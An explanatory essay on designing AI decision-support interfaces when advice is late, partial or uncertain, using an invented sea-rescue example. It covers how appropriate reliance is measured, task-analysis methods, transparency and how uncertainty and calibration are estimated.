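# Designing interfaces for AI decision support when answers are late, partial or uncertain

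## Appropriate trust and how it is measured

AI decision support is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. A radiologist may read a scan with a model's suggested diagnosis beside it, and a loan officer may see a predicted risk of default. This arrangement is appealing largely because people and models make different mistakes, so a human-AI team (a person and an AI system working on the same task) could do better than either alone. However, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that many experiments have found such teams doing worse than the AI by itself. How well a team does depends partly on what the interface shows of the advice, how early it appears, and how doubt is marked.

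The problem is harder when the decision cannot wait for a finished answer. In an invented example, a person in the sea has drifted into one of two search areas, north or south, and a rescue coordinator with one helicopter must choose which to search first. A simulation estimates where the person is now by computing drift tracks, which are paths the person could have followed under different combinations of wind and current. Its advice is to search the area where more of the tracks end. It adds tracks for as long as the coordinator waits, which improves the advice, but the person gets colder in the meantime.

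### Trust and reliance

The usual starting point for deciding how far the coordinator should trust the simulation is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the industrial engineers John Lee and Katrina See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which here means whether the coordinator sends the helicopter where the simulation points or sends it elsewhere.

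Lee and See placed several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into action if circumstances allow. One of their examples is an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to engage it. A coordinator who has to launch before the simulation has produced anything is in the same position. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank advisor but still concludes that the advice is the best available option. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

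*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, a definition with a long history in management research. Lee and See, who define trust as an attitude, had already rejected that definition. They argued that a willingness to act reflects not only trust but also workload, self-confidence and anything else that affects the choice. Both definitions separate trust from what the person finally does, which is the distinction that matters to a designer.

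### Why more trust is not the goal

Lee and See opened their review with examples of too much and too little trust in automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Current research on AI advice calls following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

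Much earlier research nevertheless treated acceptance of advice as the thing to maximise. Schemmer and colleagues explain why this made some sense at the time. Researchers often assumed that the advice was perfect, and many advisors had goals of their own. For example, a firm that sells financial products does not want its clients to become good at spotting bad recommendations. Neither condition holds for a tool that is meant to help its user and is sometimes wrong. Also, if the coordinator always follows the simulation, the team performs exactly as well as the simulation, and the coordinator only adds delay.

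Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all of a system's errors are random, the person should always follow either their own judgement or the system, whichever is more accurate on average, and no interface can improve on that. Judging case by case helps only when the person can detect some of the errors. For example, if a simulation runs on yesterday's wind forecast, a coordinator who has just heard a wind report from a nearby ship can catch the mistake.

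Lee and See describe three properties of well-matched trust. The first is calibration, which means that a person's overall trust corresponds to what the system can do. (Engineers use the same word for the match between a system's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. Users can trust a system far too much even when its confidence scores are accurate.) The second is resolution, which means that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. The third is specificity, both to the function in use and to the moment. A coordinator whose trust has high temporal specificity, in their terms, trusts the simulation less when it has run for ten seconds than when it has run for ten minutes, and less again when the weather changes.

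### Late, partial and uncertain answers

Users can adjust their trust to the situation only if the interface shows them whether an answer is late, partial or uncertain. These three conditions are easy to confuse, and the rescue case shows how they differ. All the numbers here are illustrative.

When the coordinator has asked for a forecast and the answer is late, there is no advice to follow or reject. They can only wait or act on their own judgement. They need to know how long the wait will be.

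Now suppose that 60 of a planned 1,000 tracks have finished and 36 of them end in the north. The simulation is an incremental computation, which means it gives usable results before it finishes and refines them as it continues. "60% north" is its partial result so far. The figure may well change, and the coordinator can find out whether it does by waiting.

Finally, suppose that all 1,000 tracks have finished and 600 end in the north. The answer is complete but still uncertain, so waiting longer won't help. Running more tracks would reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few of them (sampling uncertainty), but not the uncertainty that comes from using the same, possibly wrong, wind forecast for every track (model uncertainty). A radio call to a ship in the area might reduce the model uncertainty.

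If an interface prints "60% north" in both of the last two situations, the coordinator sees the same words despite having opposite reasons to act. An answer can also be late, partial or uncertain without being all three. A late answer can be excellent once it arrives. A partial answer can be nearly settled if 290 of the first 300 tracks end in the north, though the wind forecast could still be wrong. The goal of making users trust the forecast more is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which forecasts they should trust more, and when.

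### Agreement and its arithmetic

Finding out whether an interface produces appropriate reliance requires counting right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 training exercises, a coordinator chooses between north and south, and the true area becomes known afterwards. The coordinator first decides alone and is right in 70 exercises, while the AI is right in 80. Both are right in 56, only the AI in 24, only the coordinator in 14, and neither in 6. Because there are only two options, they give the same answer when both are wrong, so they initially agree in 62 exercises and disagree in 38. If coordinators always keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, the AI's advice can change their answer only in those 38.

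Here is how three imaginary interfaces might fare.

| Interface | Switched to right advice (of 24) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (of 14) | Final decisions matching the AI | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 7 | 87 | 81 |
| B | 23 | 2 | 97 | 81 |
| C | 21 | 11 | 86 | 88 |

The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice, is the easiest measure to collect because it doesn't require the person's first answer or the correct answer. B's agreement rate is ten points higher than A's, and C's is the lowest. But A and B have the same rate of correct decisions, and C's is seven points higher. A team that chose its interface by agreement rate would pick B, gain no correct decisions over A, and reject C, the only design that helped people tell good advice from bad.

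The reason follows from two equations in Schoeffer and colleagues' framework. Subtracting one from the other shows that the number of right final decisions equals the AI's own score, plus the times the person overrode wrong advice, minus the times the person overrode right advice. Under A, the coordinator overrides 13 times, 7 rightly and 6 wrongly, which gives 80 + 7 − 6 = 81. Under B, there are 3 overrides, and 80 + 2 − 1 is also 81. Under C, there are 14, and 80 + 11 − 3 = 88. Even if all 3 overrides under B had been right, the score would have been only 83. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that two interventions can look equally effective when one makes people override more and the other makes them override less. A and B are a small example of this.

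They also point out that accuracy can rise simply because people follow more of the advice. Something like this may lie behind a recent experiment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), 

reports that written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one merged verdict and by 3.8 when it split the verdict by type of input. But explanations changed how often people followed the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Whenever advice is right more often than not, a general push towards following it will lift such a score, and nobody need have become any better at judging it.

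Agreement is also a weak measure of trust because a person may agree with the AI without being influenced by it. *Why not both?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants guessed whether a person earned more than 100,000 dollars, saw a model's prediction, gave a final answer and then rated how much they had relied on the model. In 29% of the trials where participant and model agreed, the rating was below 3 out of 7. In these trials, participants had mostly followed their own view, which the model happened to share, although self-reports of influence are fallible too.

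Many researchers therefore also report the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. This measure excludes coincidental agreement but still counts good and bad switches together. The switch fraction is 66% for A, 92% for B and 63% for C.

### Switching to right advice and keeping a right answer

Schemmer and colleagues use two ratios to separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which people kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Interface A scores 75% (18/24) on the first ratio and 50% (7/14) on the second, B scores 96% and 14%, and C scores 88% and 79%. A and B are no longer tied, and B's users gave up 12 of their 14 correct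 answers when the advice was wrong.

Cases of initial agreement are left out because they inflate the result. Under A, the coordinator ends up with the AI's answer in 74 of the 80 cases where the AI is right, or 93%, but in 56 of those the coordinator already had the right answer. The 75% covers only the other 24 cases, where the coordinator started with a wrong answer and switched to the AI's in 18.

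Leaving these cases out also changes what "over-reliance" means, and published figures under that name are not always comparable. Under B, coordinators abandon a right answer in 12 of the 14 cases where they could have, which is 86%. One formula in the literature divides the same 12 by all 38 initial disagreements, which gives 32%. If over-reliance includes every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, even the 6 the coordinator would have got wrong anyway, it is 18 of 20, or 90%.

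Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with the AI's verdict, and half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. Participants who saw the highlighting switched to right advice 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for those who did not, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They kept a right answer 69.5% of the time, compared with 71.9%, a difference well within chance. Designers hope for this pattern, but the benefit was modest, and participants did not do significantly better with the AI than they had alone. The researchers had also picked the reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, which provided plenty of wrong advice to study but made the AI an unusually poor advisor.

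B's pattern also appears in real data. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed similar examples with ones that listed the important features. People who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw features alone. They also kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation, by between 1 and 25%. The intervals are wide, but the two effects change accuracy in opposite directions, so a single accuracy figure could easily have hidden both.

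The ratios require the person's first answer, and Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions contain no such step and that people may anchor on a first guess. The ratios also rest on few cases. Two more correct answers kept under A would raise its self-reliance from 50% to 64%. The six cases in which both the person and the AI were wrong are left out, although an interface that prompted a second look at them would be useful in any task with more than two options. When one ratio rises and the other falls, the pair doesn't settle which interface to choose. Schemmer and colleagues offer a yes-or-no test that counts reliance as appropriate, as far as performance goes, if the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. All three interfaces pass, since 81 is more than 80, but a test that B can pass is too lenient to guide a design.

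### Measuring against the best possible use of the advice

A deeper problem with scoring reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right is that it can count a correct decision as over-reliance. Suppose every piece of information on the coordinator's screen favours the north, 95 to 5, and the coordinator goes north, but the casualty is in the south. The usual definition calls this over-reliance, even though going north was the correct decision given the information. Guo and colleagues make this kind of objection and add that the usual definition can lead to contradictions. When teams do better than the unaided person but worse than the AI, the comparison suggests they should have followed the AI more. But in the same experiments, most of the loss comes from wrong advice that people accepted, which suggests they should have followed it less.

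Their alternative comes from statistical decision theory. They define the reliance level as the probability that the final decision is the AI's recommendation, given that the AI and the person first recommended different things. This is the same as the switch fraction, but they add a comparison with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often each party is right in each kind of case, and always follows the one more likely to be right. The ideal decision-maker's score is the benchmark, and the baseline is the better of the scores achieved by the person alone and the AI alone. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

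Suppose the screen in the exercises also shows the age of the wind data. Of the 38 disagreements, the AI is right in 22 of the 25 with fresh data, but in only 2 of the 13 with old data. The ideal player follows the AI when the data is fresh and the coordinator when it is old, and so gets 22 + 11 of the disagreements right. Adding the 56 decisions on which both were right gives 89, nine more than the baseline of 80.

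The ideal player follows the AI in 25 of the 38 disagreements. Coordinators using interface A also follow it 25 times, but they make eight fewer right decisions because they follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. Coordinators using B follow the AI 35 times. At that rate, the best strategy is to follow it in all 25 fresh cases and 10 of the old ones, which yields about 82 right decisions on average. B's users make 81. Nearly seven of their eight lost decisions come from following the AI too often (reliance loss), and about one comes from choosing the wrong cases. Coordinators using C make 88 right decisions, one short of the benchmark.

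So A and B need different fixes despite having identical accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how good the AI is in general may need to see its measured accuracy, while people who judge this correctly but still choose badly may need a better display of the case at hand, or more reason to think it through. A's coordinators probably need the age of the wind data displayed where they will notice it. Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three well-known experiments and in each found sources of loss that the original interpretation had not accounted for.

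The framework also uses payoffs, so an analyst can give more weight to a mistake in the south if the water there is colder, which none of the ratios above allows. But it is demanding to apply, because someone must estimate how often each party is right given everything on the screen, and the benchmark changes depending on what they include. The ideal player can also choose only between the person's answer and the AI's, and cannot wait for another hundred tracks.

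### What trust questionnaires add

These measures all concern behaviour. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Several standard ones exist, and shorter ones are common. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale.

Answers to trust questionnaires are a poor guide to reliance. In the hotel experiment, average trust was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, but the highlighting raised the rate of switching to correct advice by nine percentage points. A designer who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting did nothing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores and following the AI's advice, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation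 in how often people followed it. In the income experiment of *Why not both?*, participants' ratings of their own reliance were 66% higher in trials where they switched to the model's answer, while their ratings of trust were only 8% higher.

A low trust score can accompany good habits, such as checking the evidence. In the 2026 experiment, people who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Questionnaires are still useful because attitudes affect whether people adopt a tool at all, and one would have revealed the paper-mill operators' distrust. But they cannot show whether trust is appropriate, because they don't measure whether the advice was right.

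### The state of measurement

Researchers have not settled on a common measure of appropriate reliance. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments from 2018 onwards that measured it with objective metrics, and 22 of 729 results met their criteria. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, and eight agreement rates. Ten studies took the older approach of scoring every final decision against the advice, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the technology's influence over the person did good or harm.

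The gaps in this literature matter more to the rescue coordinator than the disagreements. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the studies listed their participants' lack of stake or expertise in the task as a limitation. Seven studies used simulated AI. Nearly all assumed that each question has one right answer, which is true of whether a casualty is north or south but not of a generated search plan that is sound in parts, or of the personal and moral advice that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examines.

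Raees and Papangelis also found little work on reliance when a system's performance changes over time. A running simulation's output changes during a single decision. Suppose it points north after 60 tracks and south after 1,000, and the coordinator launched north at track 60. The coordinator followed the advice on screen at launch, but scoring the decision against the final answer would count it as rejecting the advice. Any of these measures can handle this case if the system logs each partial result with the time it appeared and evaluators score the decision against the result the coordinator saw at launch.

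## Studying the decision and the people who make it

Designers can learn how a coordinator used a forecast by scoring the launch against the forecast on screen at the time, but the score does not show whether the forecast was relevant to the coordinator's decision or arrived before that decision was due. Human factors, the discipline of fitting equipment to its users, has several methods for finding this out before anyone designs the interface.

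An accurate model can fail in practice if its designers have not studied the people who will use it. In controlled tests, a deep-learning system detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, about as accurately as human specialists, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers discovered only when they went there. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts, uses the case to argue that designers should first learn, mainly by watching and interviewing users, who they are, how they divide the work and what situations can arise. The committee also found that AI developers do not commonly do this.

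### Interviews about real incidents

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recording what experts notice, remember and judge as they work. According to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), designers typically use it to identify the tasks that demand the most mental effort or depend on expert knowledge. Hierarchical task analysis, an older, related method, breaks a job into steps to find where performance fails.

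One widely used interview technique is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989. The expert chooses a memorable incident and tells it from start to finish. The interviewer then builds a timeline, marks the points where the expert could have acted differently, and goes back over each one, asking what the expert saw, what else they considered and what a beginner would have missed. A coordinator may recite the manual when asked how they choose search areas in general, but may remember ringing a harbour master to ask about the tide when talking through one particular night.

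In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2021) used the method to interview six British defence intelligence analysts for 30 to 45 minutes each. One researcher then sorted the transcripts into themes and drew a diagram of each analyst's reasoning, which the analyst checked. The themes ranged from spotting that something needed analysis, through following lines of inquiry, to defending a conclusion. One analyst said, "You can't physically research everything," and part of the analysts' skill was knowing when they had done enough.

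The researchers turned the themes into design advice. For example, a system that predicts social unrest should show its reasoning, its sources, and any missing information that could improve the prediction. In the rescue case, the system might show that a new wind report would improve the forecast. The study needed few resources for what it produced, but it drew on only six people of similar seniority. The advice is also the researchers' inference, and they had not yet built anything with it.

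Shorter interviews yield more general advice. For *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), researchers interviewed nine emergency physicians for half an hour each, including ten minutes on how they currently make decisions and fifteen on display designs. The study produced three guidelines for time-critical displays: highlight abnormalities, show how data has changed over time, and keep the design clean. A designer could have guessed most of this, but a screen that shows only the latest "60% north" doesn't follow the guideline about change.

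Interviews can also show that a display is designed for the wrong kind of thinking. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the UK's defence laboratory, draws on observing and talking to analysts, some of whom felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". It recommends considering recognition-primed decision making, Klein's account of how firefighters and other experts act under pressure. These experts recognise a situation as similar to one they have met, think of an action that fits, and imagine how it would play out, rather than comparing a list of options. If rescue coordinators work this way, a ranked list of search areas helps them less than a display of how the plan they already favour could go wrong.

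### What pilots and officials asked for

In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones. They asked each pilot about one incident in which the pilot had stepped in during automated flight and another in which the system had prompted the intervention. Their interview method has a bank of 95 prompts about what the pilot already knew, what information was available and what the pilot did, with further questions about trust. Each session took about an hour and a half. The researchers coded every transcript line by line.

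The pilots talked most about what their displays showed. Several problems stayed invisible until a reading crossed a warning threshold, and old data could look like fresh data. The study's eleven recommendations include showing trends as well as current values, flagging stale data, and displaying safe limits so that pilots do not have to remember them.

Pilots' trust depended heavily on how well they understood the aircraft and its automation. They most often linked low trust to not knowing enough about how the automation worked (17 remarks) or to not knowing the aircraft's status (16). One pilot, asked whether they had trusted the aircraft at the time, answered, "I'd say no, because I don't know what it's doing". But pilots could still trust the system after a failure they understood. Another pilot lost an engine and still trusted the system, knowing that the parachute and airbag would deploy.

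The data are pilots' recollections of incidents that ended safely, since the researchers excluded crashes. Two coders agreed only moderately on the tenth of the material they compared. The study ranks topics by how often pilots mentioned them, which is a rough guide to how much they matter.

People less directly involved in operating a system want different things. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute studied how analysts should present intelligence that machine learning helped produce. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election, using invented output from a plausible classifier.

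The officials scrutinised the AI's output much harder than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted it more to identify events than to establish causes. They would let it trigger an investigation, but would not take high-stakes action on it without corroboration from sources they could interpret. Only a minority asked for technical details about the model. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend giving everyone a plain assessment and providing performance data on request. For the assessment, analysts would reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single confidence rating.

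A single rating may suit a minister who can't rerun the model, but it would suit the rescue coordinator badly because it would merge sampling uncertainty with model uncertainty, and waiting reduces only the sampling uncertainty. The study explicitly excluded operational and tactical decisions, and it also warns that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the AI saved. A coordinator with a few minutes may have time for one radio call, so the screen should help them decide whether to make it.

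### Mapping the work

Interviews cover past incidents, and the next one may be different. Cognitive work analysis, which grew out of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's studies of industrial control rooms, instead maps the constraints that hold in any incident. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025), which applies the method, lists its five parts: the purposes and resources of the work, how people divide it, the activities and decisions involved, the strategies for carrying them out, and the skills people need.

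The part concerned with purposes and resources produces Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same work at five levels. For the rescue, the top level is the purpose, which is to get the person out of the water alive. The second level contains the priorities the coordinator must balance, such as survival time, crew safety and cover for other emergencies. The third contains the general functions, including estimating drift, searching and recovering the person. The fourth contains the capabilities of particular equipment, such as the helicopter's range and the buoy's ability to measure wind. The bottom level contains the physical objects, with their locations and condition.

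Going up the hierarchy from any item shows why it is there, and going down shows how the team can achieve it. If the wind buoy fails, the analyst goes up to the function it serves, estimating drift, and back down to find another way to do that, such as a passing ship with a wind gauge. An interface designed around the hierarchy could show the coordinator that substitute even if no one had needed it before. Designers can also use the hierarchy to describe controls in the user's own terms.

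This kind of analysis takes time because the analyst has to study manuals, equipment and procedures as well as people. The result is a set of diagrams that someone still has to turn into a screen. For a small tool with one user and one decision, a few good interviews are probably a better use of time.

### What the user must perceive, understand and anticipate

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in 1995: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. To find out what a user needs at each level, an analyst interviews experts about their goals, lists the decisions each goal involves, and asks what the experts would ideally know when making each decision. The resulting list of information requirements doesn't depend on any existing screen.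 A coordinator choosing a search area needs to perceive the wind reading and its age, understand whether the drift forecast still fits the weather, and anticipate where the missing person will be when the helicopter arrives.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used Endsley's levels of situation awareness to organise what an automated system should reveal. The first level covers the system's current state, goals and proposed action ("search north, 600 of 1,000 tracks finished"). The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered ("most tracks end there under this morning's wind forecast"). The third covers what it expects to happen, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of that projection. They do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that shows a system is unreliable should lower trust.

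Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues allow a display to leave out the reasoning. They suggest that the proposed action and projected outcome may be enough when time is short. This advice is risky for the rescue because the reasoning includes the wind forecast, which is the part of the simulation that the coordinator is best placed to correct.

Experiments give the model mixed support. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several. In one, students chose between plans that a simulated agent suggested for a group of unmanned vehicles. They followed good advice and rejected bad advice most reliably when the screen showed all three of the model's levels, and they took no longer to decide. A follow-up separated uncertainty from the other projections. People again performed best with the fullest display,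 but they responded more slowly. In an experiment with a simulated supply-carrying robot, adding uncertainty to the other information brought no further benefit.

In a convoy experiment described in the same review, an agent recommended route changes to people who knew little about the alternative route. Giving a reason, such as dense fog ahead, made them less likely to accept bad recommendations uncritically. But when the agent also stated how old the information was ("1 hour"), participants did about as badly as those who received no reason. The researchers suspect that people found the time hard to interpret.

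The age of the wind data matters in the rescue too, but a coordinator who sees only the number has to work out whether six hours is a long time for wind. They wouldn't have to if the system told them that nearby ships now report a different wind. The convoy experiment didn't test this kind of message, so a separate trial would be needed.

### Tool or teammate

The 2018 review also proposes that information should flow both ways, with the person telling the system about their goals and reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether designers should treat the system as a teammate, as this proposal does.

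The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should not call a system a teammate, because the word raises expectations they may be unable to meet. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the system serves the person's goals and the person stays in control. *Hitting the Books*, an article against humanlike robots, argues that people's social responses to humanlike machines don't show that such machines work best. Imitating a colleague may distract designers from things computers do better than colleagues, such as searching huge databases or filling a display with information.

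The National Academies committee saw merit in these arguments but reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that a team consists of members who depend on one another to reach a shared goal. They need not be equals, or even human, since military teams have long included animals. A contributor to the *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*, an online group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, similarly suggests thinking of machine teammates as another species. On this view, using the word "team" lets designers draw on decades of research on what makes teams work.

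The National Academies committee itself judged that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates. It said that a human-AI team would not outperform its members working alone unless people could predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. The committee's report adds that it is unclear whether models of human teams apply to teams that include AI. In one of its examples, a synthetic member of a three-member drone crew could exchange messages with the humans but failed to anticipate what they needed to know. They had to ask, which delayed the work. They then began to behave the same way, and coordination broke down across the crew.

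AI has become far more capable since then, but decision-support interfaces have changed less. In *AI as Teammate or Tool*, Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 recent works and concluded that the systems remain largely passive. They attribute this to designers' preoccupation with explanations, not to the underlying models. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes a third metaphor, the sidekick, arguing that the debate hides things practitioners need.

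For decision support, "tool" is the safer starting point because it leaves no doubt about who decides. The drone crew shows that designers should also have the system give people information before they ask for it, as a colleague would. If the simulation's result swings from north to south after launch, the coordinator should hear about it at once, and an alarm can alert them without anyone having to think of it as a colleague.

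### Looking for failures in advance

An alarm that goes off every minute would be no help, and designers can look for problems like this on paper. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, published a procedure for doing so in December 2025:

1. Draw the activity as a diagram with separate lanes for the person and the machine, showing how each observes, interprets, decides and acts.
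2. Mark every point where something passes between the lanes.
3. Check each of these points against a general list of failures.
4. Restate each failure in terms of the particular job.
5. Trace its causes back through the diagram and its effects forward.

The general list includes six questions about the machine. How often is its output acceptable? Do its errors have a pattern? Does the same input always give the same output? Can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? How does it handle and report confidence? Does its performance decline gradually when conditions fall outside those it was designed for? The analyst also asks whether people might use the output in ways the designer did not intend, or stop using it.

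The paper's example is an invented assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. One failure is that the recommended sequence keeps changing. Another is that the controller can't understand it quickly enough. This second failure can lead to under-reliance, where controllers start to ignore the assistant, or to over-reliance, where they accept its recommendations without understanding them.

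The drift simulation has the first problem whenever the tracks split almost evenly, because each new batch can flip the advice. A standard remedy is hysteresis, or requiring stronger evidence to reverse a recommendation than to keep it. For example, the screen might switch from north to south only when at least 55% of tracks end in the south. However, this also delays genuine reversals.

None of the six questions is about whether the output arrives in time, although the authors mention that further lists could cover time-dependency. Designers of slow systems should add one that is. The procedure is a disciplined way of thinking, but its authors offer no evidence that it catches more failures than experienced engineers would find without it.

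### A decision table for the rescue

A designer can bring the results together in a table with one row per decision. The entries and numbers in the table below are invented for illustration; a real table would come from work with coordinators. The simulation starts at minute 0 and finishes 100 tracks a minute, so all 1,000 are ready at minute 10. The helicopter crew is ready at minute 4. A ship takes two minutes to answer a request for a wind report.

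Suppose the designers learn from interviews that the routes from the base to the two areas are the same for the first two minutes of flight. "Where do I send the helicopter?" is then several decisions with different deadlines.

| Decision | Deadline | Cost of each error | Information needed | What the AI can supply by then | What the coordinator knows that the AI does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
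| Ask a ship for a wind report? | Minute 1 | Asking needlessly: lost attention at a busy moment. Not asking: every track may use the wrong wind. | Age of the wind data; ships nearby | Age and source of its wind data at once; only 100 tracks | Which crews answer quickly and report accurately |
| Launch? | Minute 4 | Launching needlessly: no helicopter for another call. Holding back: the person gets colder. | Whether the call is genuine; flying conditions; survival time | A survival estimate; the 400 finished tracks do not affect this choice | How the caller sounded; other incidents; the state of the crew |
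| North or south first? | Minute 6, where the routes divide | Either way: time lost searching the wrong area, with a higher cost where the water is colder | Likely position on arrival; how settled the forecast is; whether the wind is right | 600 tracks, or 300 if it restarted with new wind data at minute 3 | A sighting or local current missing from the simulation |
| Redirect the helicopter? | Minute 12, the last point with enough fuel to search the other area | Turning wrongly: abandoning the right area. Staying wrongly: no time to search the other. | What has changed since minute 6; fuel | All 1,000 tracks at minute 10, or 900 with the new wind by minute 12 | What the crew can see; how thoroughly they have searched |

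The most urgent decision comes before the simulation has produced much. The interface should therefore show the age of the wind data as soon as the simulation starts. A designer focused only on presenting the forecast might put it in small print beneath the finished result, nine minutes too late for the coordinator to make the best use of a radio call. The north-south split can stay in the background until the helicopter is in the air, because delaying the launch for a clearer answer would tell the coordinator nothing they couldn't learn in the first two minutes of flight.

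## Producing uncertainty estimates worth showing

By minute 10, the coordinator's screen can show that 600 of 1,000 simulated tracks end in the north. This count becomes a confidence score, the probability that the advice is right, only if people are in the north on about 60% of the occasions when the simulation gives that figure. Someone has to check this by comparing the simulation's past output with where people turned up, because running it for longer cannot establish it. The check should preferably happen before any coordinator sees a percentage.

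### Sampling uncertainty and model uncertainty

Sampling uncertainty is easy to calculate. If a share p of n tracks ends in the north, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of p. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tracks. If 60% of tracks end in the north, the interval extends 12 percentage points either side after 60 tracks and 3 points after 1,000.

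The interval describes the share the simulation would settle on if it ran forever, which may be far from the truth. Suppose the wind forecast is wrong, and the correct one would put only 30% of tracks in the north. The screen shows 48–72% after 60 tracks and 57–63% after 1,000. Neither range contains 30%, but the later one looks much more trustworthy. If a display shows only sampling uncertainty, it will look more certain the longer the simulation runs, even when the forecast is wrong.

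Designers can estimate some of the model uncertainty by varying the inputs. For example, they could divide the simulation's 1,000 tracks among five plausible wind forecasts, 200 each, and find 78%, 70%, 64%, 52% and 36% of the tracks in the north. The average is still 60%. Sampling error accounts for only about 7 points either way in each figure, so most of the 42-point spread comes from the wind, and a radio call to check the wind would reduce the uncertainty more than another thousand tracks would. The spread is still too narrow if all five forecasts used data from the same faulty buoy.

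Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty differently. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) defines aleatoric uncertainty as inherent unpredictability, like that of a dice roll, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. Unpredictable gusts cause aleatoric uncertainty, while too few tracks and a bad wind forecast both cause epistemic uncertainty. A screen that reported "high epistemic uncertainty" would therefore leave the coordinator unsure whether to wait or pick up the radio.

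Systems that learn from examples have the most model uncertainty when a case looks unlike their training data. Tomsett and colleagues warn that such cases cause errors no matter how much data the system learned from. One way to detect them is to train a second network to reconstruct a case's inputs from the main model's internal summary of them. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar case. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) weights the reconstruction errors by how much each input matters to the prediction, which also shows which inputs the uncertainty comes from. In one wrong prediction of lung cancer, the method traced about half of the uncertainty to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said they needed to know how much the man smoked.

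### Calibration and its error

A system is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level it displays, the percentage of answers that are right equals the stated confidence. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a system falls short of this. To compute it, an evaluator groups past answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group.

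In a hypothetical set of 300 past answers, the system gave 200 answers 90% confidence, and 150 of those (75%) were right, a gap of 15 percentage points. It gave the other 100 answers 60% confidence, and 58 were right, a gap of 2 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers, which is (200 × 15 + 100 × 2) / 300, or about 10.7 points.

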